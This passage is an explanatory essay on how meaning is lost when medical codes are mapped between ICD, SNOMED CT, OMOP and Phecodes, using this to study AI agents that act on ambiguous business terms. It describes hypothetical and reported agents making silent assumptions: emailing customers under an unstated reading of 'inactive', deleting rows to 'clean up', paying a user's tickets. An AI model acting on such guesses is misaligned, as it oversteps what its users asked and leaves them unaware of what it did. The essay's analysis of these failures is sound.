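# What failures in mapping medical codes teach about AI agents that act on ambiguous definitions

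## What are clinical maps, and what does it mean for an agent to act on a business definition?

Medical coding replaces a written diagnosis, drug or test with a short code from a fixed list, so that computers can count it, compare it and bill for it. There are many such lists, and hospitals, insurers and researchers often have records coded with one list when they need them in another. A clinical map is a published table or set of rules for translating codes from one list to another. It links each source code, the one in the original record, to a target code in the other list.

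AI agents now do a similar kind of translation. An agent is a system that uses tools, for example to run queries or send emails, to pursue a goal that someone gives it in words. If those words include a term like "inactive customer", the agent has to turn the term into a condition that a database can check. An organisation's own rule for what counts as an inactive customer is a business definition.

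### The coding systems and why each exists

In a textbook chapter on medical vocabularies, Ostropolets traces lists of illnesses to London's Bills of Mortality, which sorted the city's deaths under 62 diseases in 1660. The best-known modern list is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes and many countries adapt. The United States used its own version of the ninth revision, ICD-9-CM, from 1979 until 1 October 2015, when ICD-10-CM replaced it for diagnoses.

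Both versions exist mainly for statistics and payment. According to the CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*, a background page from the US public health agency, clinicians and professional coders assign the codes, and "secondary users" such as researchers and health departments work with the coded data. The page also lists the reasons for the switch. ICD-9-CM no longer matched clinical knowledge, and its structure left little room for new codes. American death statistics had also moved to ICD-10 in 1999, so the country could not directly compare its figures on illness and death.

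SNOMED CT, by contrast, is a terminology for documenting care in electronic health records. The release that *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* examined had 370,014 concepts, compared with 99,130 codes in ICD-10-CM and 17,564 in ICD-9-CM. According to *SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM map and the I-MAGIC tool* (Fung, 2017), ICD codes are a poor substitute in clinical care because they cover too little, lack detail, and have no logical definitions that a computer could use.

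The two systems also differ in how they define their entries. A SNOMED CT concept gets its meaning from explicit links to other concepts, such as the "is a" link from atrial fibrillation to atrial arrhythmia. ICD-10-CM sorts diseases into what the National Library of Medicine's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) calls "buckets", and how much each bucket covers depends on the buckets next to it. The document gives the example of eosinophilic peritonitis, a rare inflammation of the lining of the abdomen (the peritoneum). Software that matches names alone may file it as a disorder of white blood cells. A mapper who reads the SNOMED CT links sees that it is an inflammation of the peritoneum and chooses K65.8, "Other peritonitis", a residual code for cases that the more specific codes don't cover.

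Because several coding systems are in use, codes have to be translated between them. A hospital that documents in SNOMED CT still has to bill in ICD-10-CM, and one with records from before 2015 has ICD-9-CM codes that don't match newer data directly. The problem is largest for researchers, because they want to study patients from many institutions and countries at once, and each has its own codes.

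The OMOP common data model, maintained by a research network called OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), addresses that last need. OHDSI's *OMOP CDM v6* gives the model's purpose as analysing several data sources together under one standard. The model provides an agreed set of database tables and one agreed "standard concept" for each clinical idea. For diagnoses, the standard concept usually comes from SNOMED CT. The main fields of the clinical tables accept only standard concepts, as OHDSI's *Mapping of Concepts* explains, so whoever converts a hospital's data has to map every other code to a standard one first.

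Only some of those translations are exact. In the December 2025 release of the National Library of Medicine's *ICD-9-CM Diagnostic Codes to SNOMED CT Map*, 7,364 of 11,848 codes have a single SNOMED CT counterpart. Another 3,558 have several candidates and need human review, and 926 have none. When OMOP's editors find no equivalent, they use a broader match, which is a target code more general than the source. For example, they map "Bitten by goose" to "Peck by bird".

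### One diagnosis, from the clinic to a query

Suppose a cardiologist in 2012 writes "paroxysmal atrial fibrillation" in a patient's notes. Atrial fibrillation is a common disturbance of the heart's rhythm. "Paroxysmal" means that it comes in episodes, which typically last from several hours up to a day and stop by themselves, according to MedGen's *Paroxysmal atrial fibrillation*. SNOMED CT has a code for exactly this condition, 282825002.

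But in 2012 the hospital has to bill in ICD-9-CM, so the coder enters 427.31, the code for atrial fibrillation. Pandey, Willis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mid-Life Cardiorespiratory Fitness, Obesity, and Risk of Atrial Fibrillation* that this code covers paroxysmal, persistent and permanent cases. The notes still describe the case as paroxysmal, but the code does not.

Some years later the hospital converts its billing records to OMOP. The map converts 427.31 to SNOMED CT 49436004, "Atrial fibrillation", which OMOP stores under its own number, 313217. This step loses nothing, since the two codes mean the same thing. The converted row also keeps the original code, as OHDSI's *OMOP CDM and Vocabulary* (2024) recommends for checking data quality. But the original code can't show which type of fibrillation the patient had, because 427.31 never specified it.

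To find patients with the condition, a researcher first writes a concept set, the list of codes that stands for a condition in a query. In the heart attack example from Kostka's *Defining Cohorts*, one entry includes "Myocardial infarction" and everything beneath it in the hierarchy, and a second excludes "Old myocardial infarction" and everything beneath that. These two entries expand to nearly a hundred standard concepts, which in turn stand for hundreds of source codes. For atrial fibrillation, the researcher includes concept 313217 and its descendants, and the query gains a line such as `condition_concept_id IN (313217, ...)`.

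Kostka insists that a list of codes is not enough to define a cohort, the group of patients that a definition selects. A cohort also needs rules for how to use the codes, such as whether to count only the first occurrence or any occurrence, and when a patient enters and leaves. These rules matter because the data came from billing, where a claim with a diagnosis code may record a new event or only a follow-up visit about an old one. Pandey and colleagues, who worked directly with ICD-9 codes in claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, counted someone as having atrial fibrillation after one inpatient claim with code 427.31, or two outpatient claims within a year. In earlier validation work, this approach identified 94% of people who had the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly excluded 99% of those who did not (its specificity).

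The missing word did no harm when the question was who developed atrial fibrillation, but it matters if the researcher wants only paroxysmal cases. A search for 282825002 includes that concept and its descendants but not the more general concept above it, so it omits the 2012 patient without showing an error.

After 2015, the same patient's type of atrial fibrillation would more likely have been recorded. ASE's *Conversion of Select ICD-9-CM Codes/Categories to ICD-10-CM* (2015), a reference sheet for heart specialists, lists the old code, 427.31, alongside separate new codes for paroxysmal, persistent, chronic and unspecified atrial fibrillation, and advises considering the more specific codes first. Following that advice requires the patient's notes, so a program that has only 427.31 cannot do it. The more specific codes also help only when people use them. *Healthcare utilization and clinical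 outcomes after ablation of atrial fibrillation* cites an unpublished analysis in which 40% of inpatient claims for the condition in 2016 and 2017 still had the unspecified code.

*Lost in transformation* (Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues, 2026) follows kidney diagnoses along the same route, from clinical encounter to billable code to research terminology. It calls the loss of correspondence between the billing code and its research version "semantic drift". The term doesn't cover what happened to the patient with paroxysmal fibrillation, because that detail was lost earlier, between the encounter and the billing code.

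### One request, from words to an email

An agent takes fewer steps to get from words to data, and then it acts. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop. A language model receives a request and any available context, picks a tool, and fills in the tool's parameters. The tool runs and returns its output to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question, or finishes.

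Suppose an online shop sells single orders, automatic monthly deliveries and a paid membership. A marketing manager tells an AI agent, "Email our inactive customers." The agent has one tool for querying the customer database and another for sending email. It finds no column named "inactive", but it does find the date of each customer's last order, so it writes the filter `last_order < today - 365 days`. It then drafts a message with a discount code and sends it to every address the filter returns, without any step failing.

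The filter is one reasonable reading of "inactive". Two other reasonable readings are "has not logged in for 90 days" and "has ended the membership". Four made-up customers are enough to show how much the three readings differ.

| Customer | Last order | Last login | Membership | Inactive under which reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 months ago | yesterday | running | no order in a year |
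| Ben | last week, by automatic delivery | 7 months ago | running | no login in 90 days |
| Chloe | 2 months ago | 3 weeks ago | cancelled | membership ended |
| Dev | 3 years ago | 3 years ago | cancelled | all of them |

Each reading selects two people, and only Dev is on every list. Under the login reading, Ben gets a discount and a reminder that he has not visited for a while, although he pays for a delivery every month and the shop might prefer not to draw his attention to that payment. Under the reading the agent chose, Chloe gets no message, though she may be the person the manager had in mind.

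If the agent does not tell the manager which reading it used, it has made a silent assumption. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for clarification, calls this the "silent failure" and illustrates it with an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. She and her colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. They class this as misalignment, though the agent has no malicious intent and is acting on a guess about what the user wanted.

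If the shop had written down its definition of "inactive" in a form the agent could use, the agent might not have had to guess. Data teams call a set of such definitions a semantic layer.

### What asking can settle

"Inactive" is ambiguous because it has two or more plausible meanings and somebody knows which one is intended. The manager's request is also underspecified, because it leaves out something needed to carry it out, namely what the email should say. Choosing a meaning for "inactive" doesn't supply that. She et al. use a broader definition, in which a request is underspecified whenever its words and context together don't determine a single course of action. By that definition "inactive" would count too, unless the context settled its meaning. The narrower definition is more useful for a comparison with medical codes, since it separates choosing between meanings from supplying a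 missing item. Under either definition, a short question to the manager solves the problem.

Asking what the query means doesn't help the researcher who wants paroxysmal cases, because the query is already clear. The problem is information loss in the data, where the source held a distinction that the target code cannot express. The researcher can recover that distinction only from the source, which here means the cardiologist's notes, if they still exist and the researcher may read them.

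Ambiguity is a problem for clinical maps as well as for business definitions. The National Library of Medicine's specification for translating SNOMED CT into ICD-10-CM provides for both ambiguity and missing details. When a concept's formal name conflicts with its defining links, the mappers mark it as ambiguous, and a committee of editors has to resolve the conflict before anyone completes the map. When the right billing code depends on facts about the patient, the map entry includes rules that software can check against the record, and if the record lacks the answer, the software can prompt the physician. That works at discharge, when the physician is at the keyboard. Ten years later there may be nobody left to ask, in which case the missing detail can't be recovered.

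Business data can lose distinctions in the same way. Say the online shop once recorded "paused" and "cancelled" memberships separately, but merged both into "ended" when it moved to new software. The agent rightly asks the manager what "inactive" means, and the manager says it means people who paused, not those who cancelled. The definition is now clear, but the agent still can't build the list because both groups are now recorded as "ended". If it treats the manager's reply as permission to go ahead, it will email both groups.

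It is sometimes hard to know in advance which kind of gap an agent faces. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about a company's data, includes questions whose answers depend on a fact that neither the question nor any document states. Asking is enough if a colleague remembers the fact, but if nobody does, the agent has to look for another record or report that it cannot answer.

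### The comparison

In both settings, an exact filter replaces words, and it runs without an error whether or not it has kept their meaning. Researchers have spent years measuring the resulting errors in medicine and testing ways to reduce them. The question is whether agents that act on loosely worded business terms go wrong in the same way, and whether the remedies that worked for medical codes would work for them. But the editors of a map choose a target once, and their choice then applies to every record with that source code, whereas an agent may choose again for each request. There is also usually a person who could answer an agent's questions.

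## How does meaning get lost when one code is translated into another?

The editors of a map have to judge whether each candidate target code covers the same patients as the source code, and five labels are enough to record the answer. The target is *equal* if it covers exactly the same patients, *broader* if it covers all of them and others too, and *narrower* if it covers only some of them. It is *both* if it drops one detail and adds another, so that each code covers patients the other doesn't. It is *incorrect* if it describes a different condition.

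*Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* (Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues, 2022) gives real cases of all five, though it sorts them into coarser groups. UK Biobank is a research database on half a million British volunteers. Its general practitioners' records use Read codes, an older British system, which Stroganov and colleagues translated into ICD-10 and its American version.

| Source code (Read) | Target code (ICD) | Label | What changes |
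|---|---|---|---|
| Enteritis due to rotavirus | A08.0 Rotaviral enteritis | equal | nothing |
| Malignant neoplasm of rib | C41.3 Malignant neoplasm of ribs, sternum and clavicle | broader | two other bones come in |
| Rubella | B06.9 Rubella without complication | narrower | patients with complications drop out |
| Dog bite of foot | W54.0XXA Bitten by dog, initial encounter | both | the foot disappears, "initial encounter" is new |
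| Osteoarthritis | E70.2, a disorder of amino-acid metabolism | incorrect | it is another disease |

A label describes one pair of codes, but the harm from mapping that pair also depends on which other codes map to the same target and on what the researcher is looking for.

### Several source codes, one target

Merging several codes into one is usually harmless, because a research map exists to bring codes with the same meaning together. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* (Reich, Ostropolets et al., 2024) reports that many-to-one is the most common kind of mapping in OMOP. For example, 17 source codes from Read, ICD-9-CM and other systems map to a single SNOMED CT concept for a tumour of uncertain behaviour in the larynx. Merging causes problems when codes with different meanings share a target and somebody needs only one of them.

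Suppose a map sends source codes *a* and *b* to the same target *t*, and a definition wants patients with *a* but not those with *b*. After the conversion, every record that held *a* and every record that held *b* reads *t*. A query on the target codes can include *t* or leave it out, and either way it treats both groups alike. Including *t* brings in everyone with *b*, and leaving it out loses everyone with *a*. If the groups have no patients in common, and n(*a*) and n(*b*) are their sizes, then

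smallest possible error = min( n(*a*), n(*b*) ).

That is above zero whenever both groups have anyone in them, however skilled the person who writes the query.

With 900 patients under *a* and 100 under *b*, including *t* returns 1,000 people, of whom 100 are wrong, equal to 11% of the 900 true cases. Excluding *t* loses all 900, so including it is clearly better. With the sizes swapped, excluding *t* makes fewer errors, 100 instead of 900, but it misses every patient the researcher wanted and returns nobody. Someone who badly needs to find these patients might still include *t*. On a simple count, that makes sense if missing one patient is more than nine times as bad as adding a wrong one.

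Patients often have several codes, which reduces the number of errors. A person with both *a* and *b* belongs in the cohort anyway, and a person with *a* and another wanted code is found through that other code. Including *t* therefore wrongly adds only the people who have *b* and no wanted code, and excluding it misses only the people whose one wanted code was *a*.

In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018) translated nine published ICD-9-CM definitions into SNOMED CT and ran them on the records of a New York hospital system. The definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder included 314.0, "Attention deficit disorder of childhood", but not the more specific 314.00, "Attention deficit disorder without mention of hyperactivity". Both codes map to SNOMED CT 192127007, "Child attention deficit disorder", so the translation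 lost the distinction between them.

Hripcsak and colleagues left out the target that 314.0 and 314.00 share. Insurers reimburse 314.00 but not 314.0, so the researchers expected 314.00, the unwanted code, to be much more common. Their hand-built query missed 19 of 14,399 patients and added no wrong ones. An automatic translation, which kept every target of every wanted code, missed nobody but added 1,362 wrong patients. The better choice depended on a fact about American billing that the map doesn't contain. Translating into ICD-10-CM instead would not have helped much, because there 314.00 shares a single target with 314.01, which the definition also included.

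Merging the codes for diabetic coma is more worrying clinically. ICD-9-CM has separate codes for coma in type 1 diabetes (250.31) and type 2 (250.30), but both map to "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus", as do two other codes, so that target alone can't distinguish the two types. Still, the hand-built definition of type 1 diabetes lost only 23 of 27,861 patients, presumably because most people with a coma code also had another diabetes code. Eight targets in that definition had more than one source code, and only this one changed the cohort. The appendicitis definition included the whole family of codes, so merging codes within the family did no harm.

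Some maps merge codes on purpose and on a much larger scale. Phecodes group ICD codes into categories for genetic research. In the kidney diagnoses that Nestor and colleagues examined, a single Phecode covered as many as 51 ICD codes. This suits a study that needs large groups, but someone who wants only one of the 51 has to accept the other 50 or go back to the source codes.

### One source code, several targets

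A single code can also hold several facts, and the target system may have a code for each fact but none for the combination. ICD-9-CM V37.0, "Other multiple, mates liveborn and stillborn, born in hospital", describes a multiple birth in which some of the babies lived and others did not. Klann, Joss and colleagues (2019), in *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program*, point out that OMOP splits it into three SNOMED CT concepts: "multiple birth", "live birth" and "stillbirth". A search for live births then returns this record, which Klann and colleagues consider a potential false positive because the source code was about a multiple birth. A search for stillbirths also returns it, and the target codes don't show that the three concepts belong together.

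When one code is split into two concepts, the requirement that a patient have both is lost. A query on a concept set finds patients who match any concept in it. If the source code meant X and Y together, a set containing X and Y finds patients with X or Y, usually a much larger group. Gold, Zhang and colleagues, in *ICD10–SNOMED mapping pitfalls*, came across this problem while converting lists of codes for a national COVID-19 database. ICD-10-CM E11.10, type 2 diabetes with ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) but without coma, becomes "Diabetic ketoacidosis without coma" and "Type 2 diabetes mellitus". A concept set containing both therefore returns everyone with type 2 diabetes. For this code and two others they tried, searching for patients with either concept found about four times as many as searching for patients with both.

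Requiring both concepts is better, but a single concept set can't express that, and the query may still return the wrong patients. For example, B37.2, "Candidiasis of skin and nail", is mapped to "Candidiasis" and "Disorder of integument" (the skin, hair and nails). A patient with thrush in the mouth and eczema on the arms would match a query for both concepts and their descendants, even if they had never had a yeast infection of the skin. The original code would show whether they had one.

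When a code is split into several concepts, a search for one of them still works if that concept is true of the patient by itself. Reich and colleagues give the example of M05.132, rheumatoid lung disease with rheumatoid arthritis of the left wrist. It becomes one concept for the lung and one for the wrist, and a search for either correctly finds the patient. But some parts mean something different on their own. Ostropolets describes how OMOP stores a history of peptic ulcer as "history of clinical finding" in one field and "peptic ulcer" in another. A query that reads only the second field counts an old ulcer as a current one.

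In some maps, a list of several targets means "or". The Read code "Tumor of descending colon" doesn't specify whether the tumour is benign or malignant, and ICD-10-CM has a code for each but none that covers both. Stroganov and colleagues' curators therefore listed the two codes side by side. If a program treats this list like the one for V37.0 and writes a row for each target, it gives a cancer diagnosis to every patient with a benign tumour. Both entries have the same form, one source code with several targets, so a program needs more than the list to handle them correctly.

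The osteoarthritis error in the table above came from such a list. The National Health Service's published map gives several ICD-10 targets for two Read codes for osteoarthritis, including E70.2, a disorder of amino-acid metabolism. When Stroganov and colleagues accepted every target automatically, 21,173 people appeared to have the disorder in the general practitioners' records, compared with 28 in the hospital records. After they removed the wrong targets, the count in the general practitioners' records fell to 51.

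The parts of a split code may also end up in different tables. According to Klann and colleagues, the ICD-9 code for childhood obesity produces one entry in OMOP's conditions table and another, "weight greater than 97th percentile", in its observations table. OMOP also files more than 1,300 ICD diagnosis codes as procedures, including some for vaccinations. Classifying a vaccination as a procedure is sensible, but a researcher who searches only the conditions table will miss it.

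### Broader and narrower matches

A match to a broader code still covers all the patients but drops a detail, sometimes the one the entry was written to record. Senior, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage*, sorted the diagnoses in hospital records by medical specialty, using the SNOMED CT concept attached to each. The entry "Anticoagulated", for a patient on drugs that slow blood clotting, came under "Drug therapy finding". That concept would apply equally to someone on antibiotics, and the reviewers agreed that it was too vague to assign to any specialty.

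When a code is mapped to a broader concept, it is often merged with other codes, because they usually map to that concept too. In the rheumatoid arthritis definition that Hripcsak and colleagues translated, M08.011, "Unspecified juvenile rheumatoid arthritis, right shoulder", maps to "Rheumatoid arthritis of shoulder", which omits both the side of the body and the childhood onset. The definition had to include the shoulder concept to find other patients, so it had to include the juvenile code as well. In their database, this happened to add no patients.

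Ostropolets writes that OMOP's editors accept a broader match only when they consider the lost detail irrelevant to standard research. Few would disagree with them about the goose that became an unspecified bird. But the editors decide before researchers have chosen the questions they will use the data to answer, and a particular study may be about a detail that hardly any other study needs. Counting the codes that share a target also doesn't reveal every such loss. Nestor and colleagues found poor matches even among Phecodes with a single source code, and suggest that the target was too broad.

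A narrower match makes the opposite mistake, because it adds information that nobody recorded. Stroganov and colleagues discuss a Read code for hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) that follows either surgery or ablation, which is the destruction of the gland's tissue. SNOMED CT offers the broader "Hypothyroidism" and the narrower "Postoperative hypothyroidism". If the narrower code is used for a patient who had only ablation, the record will show an operation that never happened. It is also easy to confuse the broader code with the narrower one. For a movement disorder, the same table lists "Tardive dyskinesia" as the broad choice and "Disorder of nervous system" as the narrow one, which is the wrong way round.

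They advise choosing the target code to suit the task. Broader codes give more reliable figures on how common a condition is, as long as the researcher counts at the level of the target code. Narrower codes can inflate the count for a specific disease, but they may reveal groups of patients that a broader code would hide.

### Residual codes

Residual codes are hard to translate because their names say so little about what they contain. ICD-9-CM 480.8 is "Pneumonia due to other virus not elsewhere classified". To know which viruses it covers, one has to know which ones have codes of their own. In set terms, a residual code equals its parent category minus all the specific codes beside it:

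residual = parent − (specific code 1 ∪ specific code 2 ∪ …).

A residual code covers whatever the other codes in its category leave out. A residual code with the same name in another system sits beside a different list of codes, so it covers different content. That is why no residual code in the National Library of Medicine's map from ICD-9-CM to SNOMED CT has a one-to-one target.

The same difficulty affects whole definitions. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tried to express each of 276 disease definitions as a single SNOMED CT concept and everything beneath it. This failed for definitions such as "other hemolytic anemia" and "stroke not otherwise specified", because they cover the cases left over from more specific categories, and no branch of the hierarchy contains only those cases.

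Mappers have to guess what the person who chose a residual code meant. For the Read code "Other specified hypertensive disease", Stroganov and colleagues list candidates ranging from the entire ICD-10-CM block on high blood pressure to "Other secondary hypertension", which they chose. The argument for a specific choice is that a doctor who had seen a particular form of the disease would have recorded it. They apply the same reasoning to rubella, assuming that the patient had no complications because the record mentions none. They admit that nothing guarantees doctors coded this way and that two practitioners might have put the same patient under different codes, and it is now practically impossible to ask them.

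### No target at all

Some source codes have no equivalent in the target system. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, which maps the records of a cancer centre, found no code for the drug TS-1 in RxNorm, the American drug vocabulary, because RxNorm does not cover drugs approved only in certain other countries. OHDSI has built an extension to RxNorm for such products. In other cases, the target system has not yet added equivalents for new codes. When Hripcsak and colleagues did their study, 57 recent ICD-10-CM codes for type 1 diabetes had no OMOP counterpart, among them E10.3211, which specifies the type and severity of damage to the right eye. Their hospital had not yet used any of the 57 for patients.

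A single missing code can affect many patients' records. Klann and colleagues found only a handful of missing codes in use across their hospital network, but one of them, for the combination of benzocaine and menthol, was on the records of about 50,000 patients.

OMOP records a code without a target as concept 0, which Reich and colleagues describe as a generic unknown fact. All such codes therefore look the same in the standard field, whether they stood for a cancer drug or a passport number. This is the most extreme form of merging, and again the original codes can be recovered only from the source field.

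Meaning can also be lost when a code records that something is absent. Read has a code for "No indigestion", but OMOP does not accept it as a standard concept, on the principle that a patient with no record of indigestion did not have it. If the conversion leaves the statement out, a patient who told the doctor "no" looks the same as one nobody asked.

The cancer centre also had entries, such as "oozing", "prolapse" and "for admission", that were too ambiguous or underspecified to map confidently to any target system. The clinician who wrote "oozing" could have clarified it in a few words.

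### Translation through a billing code

A hospital may have no direct map from its own terms to the research vocabulary, or may find it easier to start from the billing codes it already has. The data then go through two maps. The first, *f*, translates clinical terms into billing codes, and the second, *g*, translates billing codes into research codes. If *f* gives two terms *x* and *y* the same billing code, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*y*)) for any *g*, so improving the second map cannot restore the distinction between them. This is how the word "paroxysmal" was lost from the data for the patient with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation.

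Burrows (2020), in *Standardizing Clinical Diagnoses*, compared the direct and indirect routes for coding diagnoses in electronic records and found that they led to the same SNOMED CT code only about a quarter of the time. The indirect route lost detail, especially laterality (whether the problem was on the left or the right).

Translating through a more detailed system does not solve the problem, because missing mappings also accumulate with each translation. Stroganov and colleagues translated Read codes into ICD-10 through SNOMED CT, which is more detailed than either. The result was worse than direct translation, mainly because many of the SNOMED CT terms they reached had no ICD-10 code attached.

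### Adding all the descendants of a code

Meaning can be lost in translating the query as well as the data. This usually happens when a researcher adds descendants, meaning all the more specific concepts beneath a chosen one. Researchers have good reason to add them, because ICD-10-CM is more detailed than ICD-9-CM, so its codes often map to concepts lower in the SNOMED CT hierarchy that a query for the top concept alone would miss.

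The definition of type 2 diabetes shows the trade-off between missing patients and adding wrong ones. On data that mixed both ICD versions, Hripcsak and colleagues' automatic translation missed 1,486 of 126,828 patients and wrongly added 34 when it left out descendants. When it included all descendants, it missed none and wrongly added 1,317. Their hand-built version missed 30 and wrongly added 3.

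The translation did much worse on rheumatoid arthritis. The original definition found 9,655 true cases in the ICD-9-CM data, and the automatic translation with all descendants added 25,103 people who didn't belong. The original list included ICD-9-CM 714, "Rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory polyarthropathies". A heading that broad presumably maps to a concept with many other joint diseases beneath it. Hripcsak and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which adds a concept's descendants only if none of its immediate children is already on the list. Someone who listed only some of the children probably left the others out on purpose. This rule removed all the wrong arthritis patients but still added 1,054 wrong patients to the heart failure cohort.

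For appendicitis, by contrast, one concept and all its descendants reproduced the original cohort exactly. Using descendants works when the branch of the hierarchy matches the group the researcher has in mind. But the hierarchy follows the structure of diseases, which may not match the task. When Senior and colleagues built an oncology group, the descendants of cancer included skin cancers, which dermatologists treat at the team's hospital, so the researchers had to write a rule to exclude these cancers.

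### Change between versions

Even a correct map can go out of date when a coding system changes version. Most links between ICD-9-CM and its successor, ICD-10-CM, are only approximate. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* notes that over 90% of the official 2009 mappings from ICD-10-CM back to ICD-9-CM were not equivalent. Smaller updates also cause trouble, and they attract less attention.

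Some American coding systems reuse codes for new meanings. Reich and colleagues name three, which cover drug packages, hospital payment groups, and medical services and supplies. OMOP gives each meaning its own number and range of dates. A program that ignores the dates can attach a code's current meaning to an old record. The name of the coding system matters just as much, since the code 1001 is a painkiller called antipyrine in RxNorm and a serum specimen in another vocabulary that OMOP includes.

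Retired codes also cause problems. The National Library of Medicine keeps 268 obsolete ICD-9-CM codes in its map because old records may still contain them. OHDSI's public downloads contain only active mappings, and Ostropolets warns that removing retired mappings can affect older cohort definitions. The target of a mapping can also be retired. For about four in ten of the newer Read codes that Stroganov and colleagues checked, SNOMED CT's own map led to a term that was no longer active.

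An update can also move a concept under a new parent in the hierarchy. A query for that parent and its descendants then returns different patients, although nobody has edited the query. The meaning of a residual code can change too. If a new edition gave one of the "other" viruses its own pneumonia code, the residual code would keep its name but cover fewer cases. A chart of that code across the two editions would show a fall even if the illnesses were as common as before.

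The online shop's new software merged two statuses in much the same way when it stored both "paused" and "cancelled" memberships as "ended". Splitting can also cause errors in business data. If an import turns the status "upgraded from trial" into two rows, "trial" and "paid", a search for trial customers returns people who already pay.

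## How often is meaning lost, and how much does it change the results?

Researchers measure lost meaning in two ways. Some report the share of a map's entries that have a poor target or none. Others report how many patients a translated definition misses or wrongly includes. The two figures can differ widely because some codes appear on thousands of records and others on hardly any.

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes a map from ICD-9-CM's codes for operations and other procedures to SNOMED CT. In the December 2024 release, NLM (2024) lists no target for 1,410 of 3,645 codes (38.7%), but those codes made up only 13.1% of actual use. The opposite was true of codes with several possible targets, which were 14.0% of the list but 27.9% of use. These percentages don't measure how many patients a query would misclassify, because that also depends on which patients the query is looking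 for.

### Counting codes

In a kidney study published in October 2026, Nestor and colleagues started with the kidney-related ICD codes that a large New York hospital system had used between 1985 and 2025, and kept the 585 that at least two patients had. These codes covered 571,435 people. The team looked up each code in Phecodes, SNOMED CT and two vocabularies for genetic research: the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which lists bodily abnormalities, and Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), which lists inherited disorders. Three kidney specialists then independently rated every match as good, fair or poor, and the team used the middle rating.

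| Vocabulary | Codes with a match | Good, as a share of matches | Good, as a share of all 585 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phecodes | 558 (95%) | 22% | 21% |
| SNOMED CT | 202 (35%) | 99% | 34% |
| HPO | 70 (12%) | 99% | 12% |
| OMIM | 76 (13%) | 96% | 12% |

Neither Phecode nor SNOMED CT kept every kidney diagnosis intact. The specialists rated 39% of the Phecode matches poor and another 40% only fair. Nearly two-thirds of the codes had no match in SNOMED CT, though the specialists rated none of the existing matches poor.

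The low coverage of SNOMED CT has a lot to do with where the team got its matches: the UMLS Metathesaurus, a National Library of Medicine database that links terms across vocabularies. OMOP's own map has a SNOMED CT target for 97,126 of 99,130 ICD-10-CM codes and 17,268 of 17,564 ICD-9-CM codes, about 98% of each, according to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*. Its coverage is that high partly because it accepts broader matches, some of which the kidney specialists might have marked down. Coverage and quality therefore mean little unless both are measured.

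The ratings have several limits. The specialists saw only the names of the codes, not their place in a hierarchy or the study that would use them. A Phecode that merges many diagnoses by design will therefore rate poorly even when a researcher wants the merged group. When a code had several possible matches, the team chose the closest one before the rating, so a program that accepts every possible match would probably do worse. Each code also counted equally, regardless of how many patients had it.

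The evidence that merging codes lowers the ratings is also weaker than it first appears. Across all four vocabularies, targets that stood for more codes had lower ratings, but that comparison is mostly between Phecodes and the other three, which differ from Phecodes in other ways too. Within Phecodes alone, after adjustment for ICD version, number of patients and type of kidney disease, the odds of a better rating fell by about a quarter for each step up a logarithmic scale of codes per target (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92).

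That calculation treats every code as separate evidence, although as many as 51 of them shared a single Phecode. A vague Phecode name can lower the ratings of every code mapped to it. When Nestor and colleagues corrected for this clustering, the interval widened to between 0.50 and 1.14, which includes 1, the value for no effect. In the raw figures, the share of poor ratings also doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of source codes. Raters called 60% of matches poor where a Phecode had a single source code, 22% where it had three or four, and 41% where it had ten or more. Merging probably does lose detail, since good ratings fell to 6% in the Phecodes with the most source codes, but this study can't show how much of the lost meaning is due to merging.

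The team also did not use the translated codes to select any patients. They list the effect on genetic findings as a question for future work.

### Counting patients

Hripcsak and colleagues did select patients, using nine definitions from eMERGE, an American research initiative. eMERGE had validated the definitions and published them with explanations that let others work out what each was for. The database held records on more than 5 million people, with about 30 years of ICD-9-CM codes, plus ICD-10-CM codes from October 2015 onwards.

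To know which patients were right, the researchers needed a standard. For the ICD-9-CM data they used the original definition on the original codes. For the full database they had to decide what the definitions' authors would have wanted from ICD-10-CM, which most of the definitions didn't mention. They searched widely for candidate codes and judged them one by one against each definition's stated purpose. They then ran the translated definitions on the translated data and calculated

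error rate = (patients wrongly included + patients missed) / true cases.

The rate can exceed 100% because a query can add any number of wrong patients. The table gives the rates for the full database, calculated from the published counts. The two heart failure rows differ because one definition is used to include patients in a study and the other to exclude them from one.

| Condition | True cases | Hand-built concept set | Automatic, mapped concepts only | Automatic, with all descendants |
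|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, to include | 75,626 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Heart failure, to exclude | 75,958 | 0 | 1.8% | 0 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 27,935 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 126,828 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Appendicitis | 9,920 | 0 | 0.08% | 0 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 14,547 | 0.13% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Cataract | 50,953 | 0.08% | 0.13% | 4.8% |
| Crohn's disease | 4,679 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
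| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,793 | 0.26% | 0.26% | 257% |

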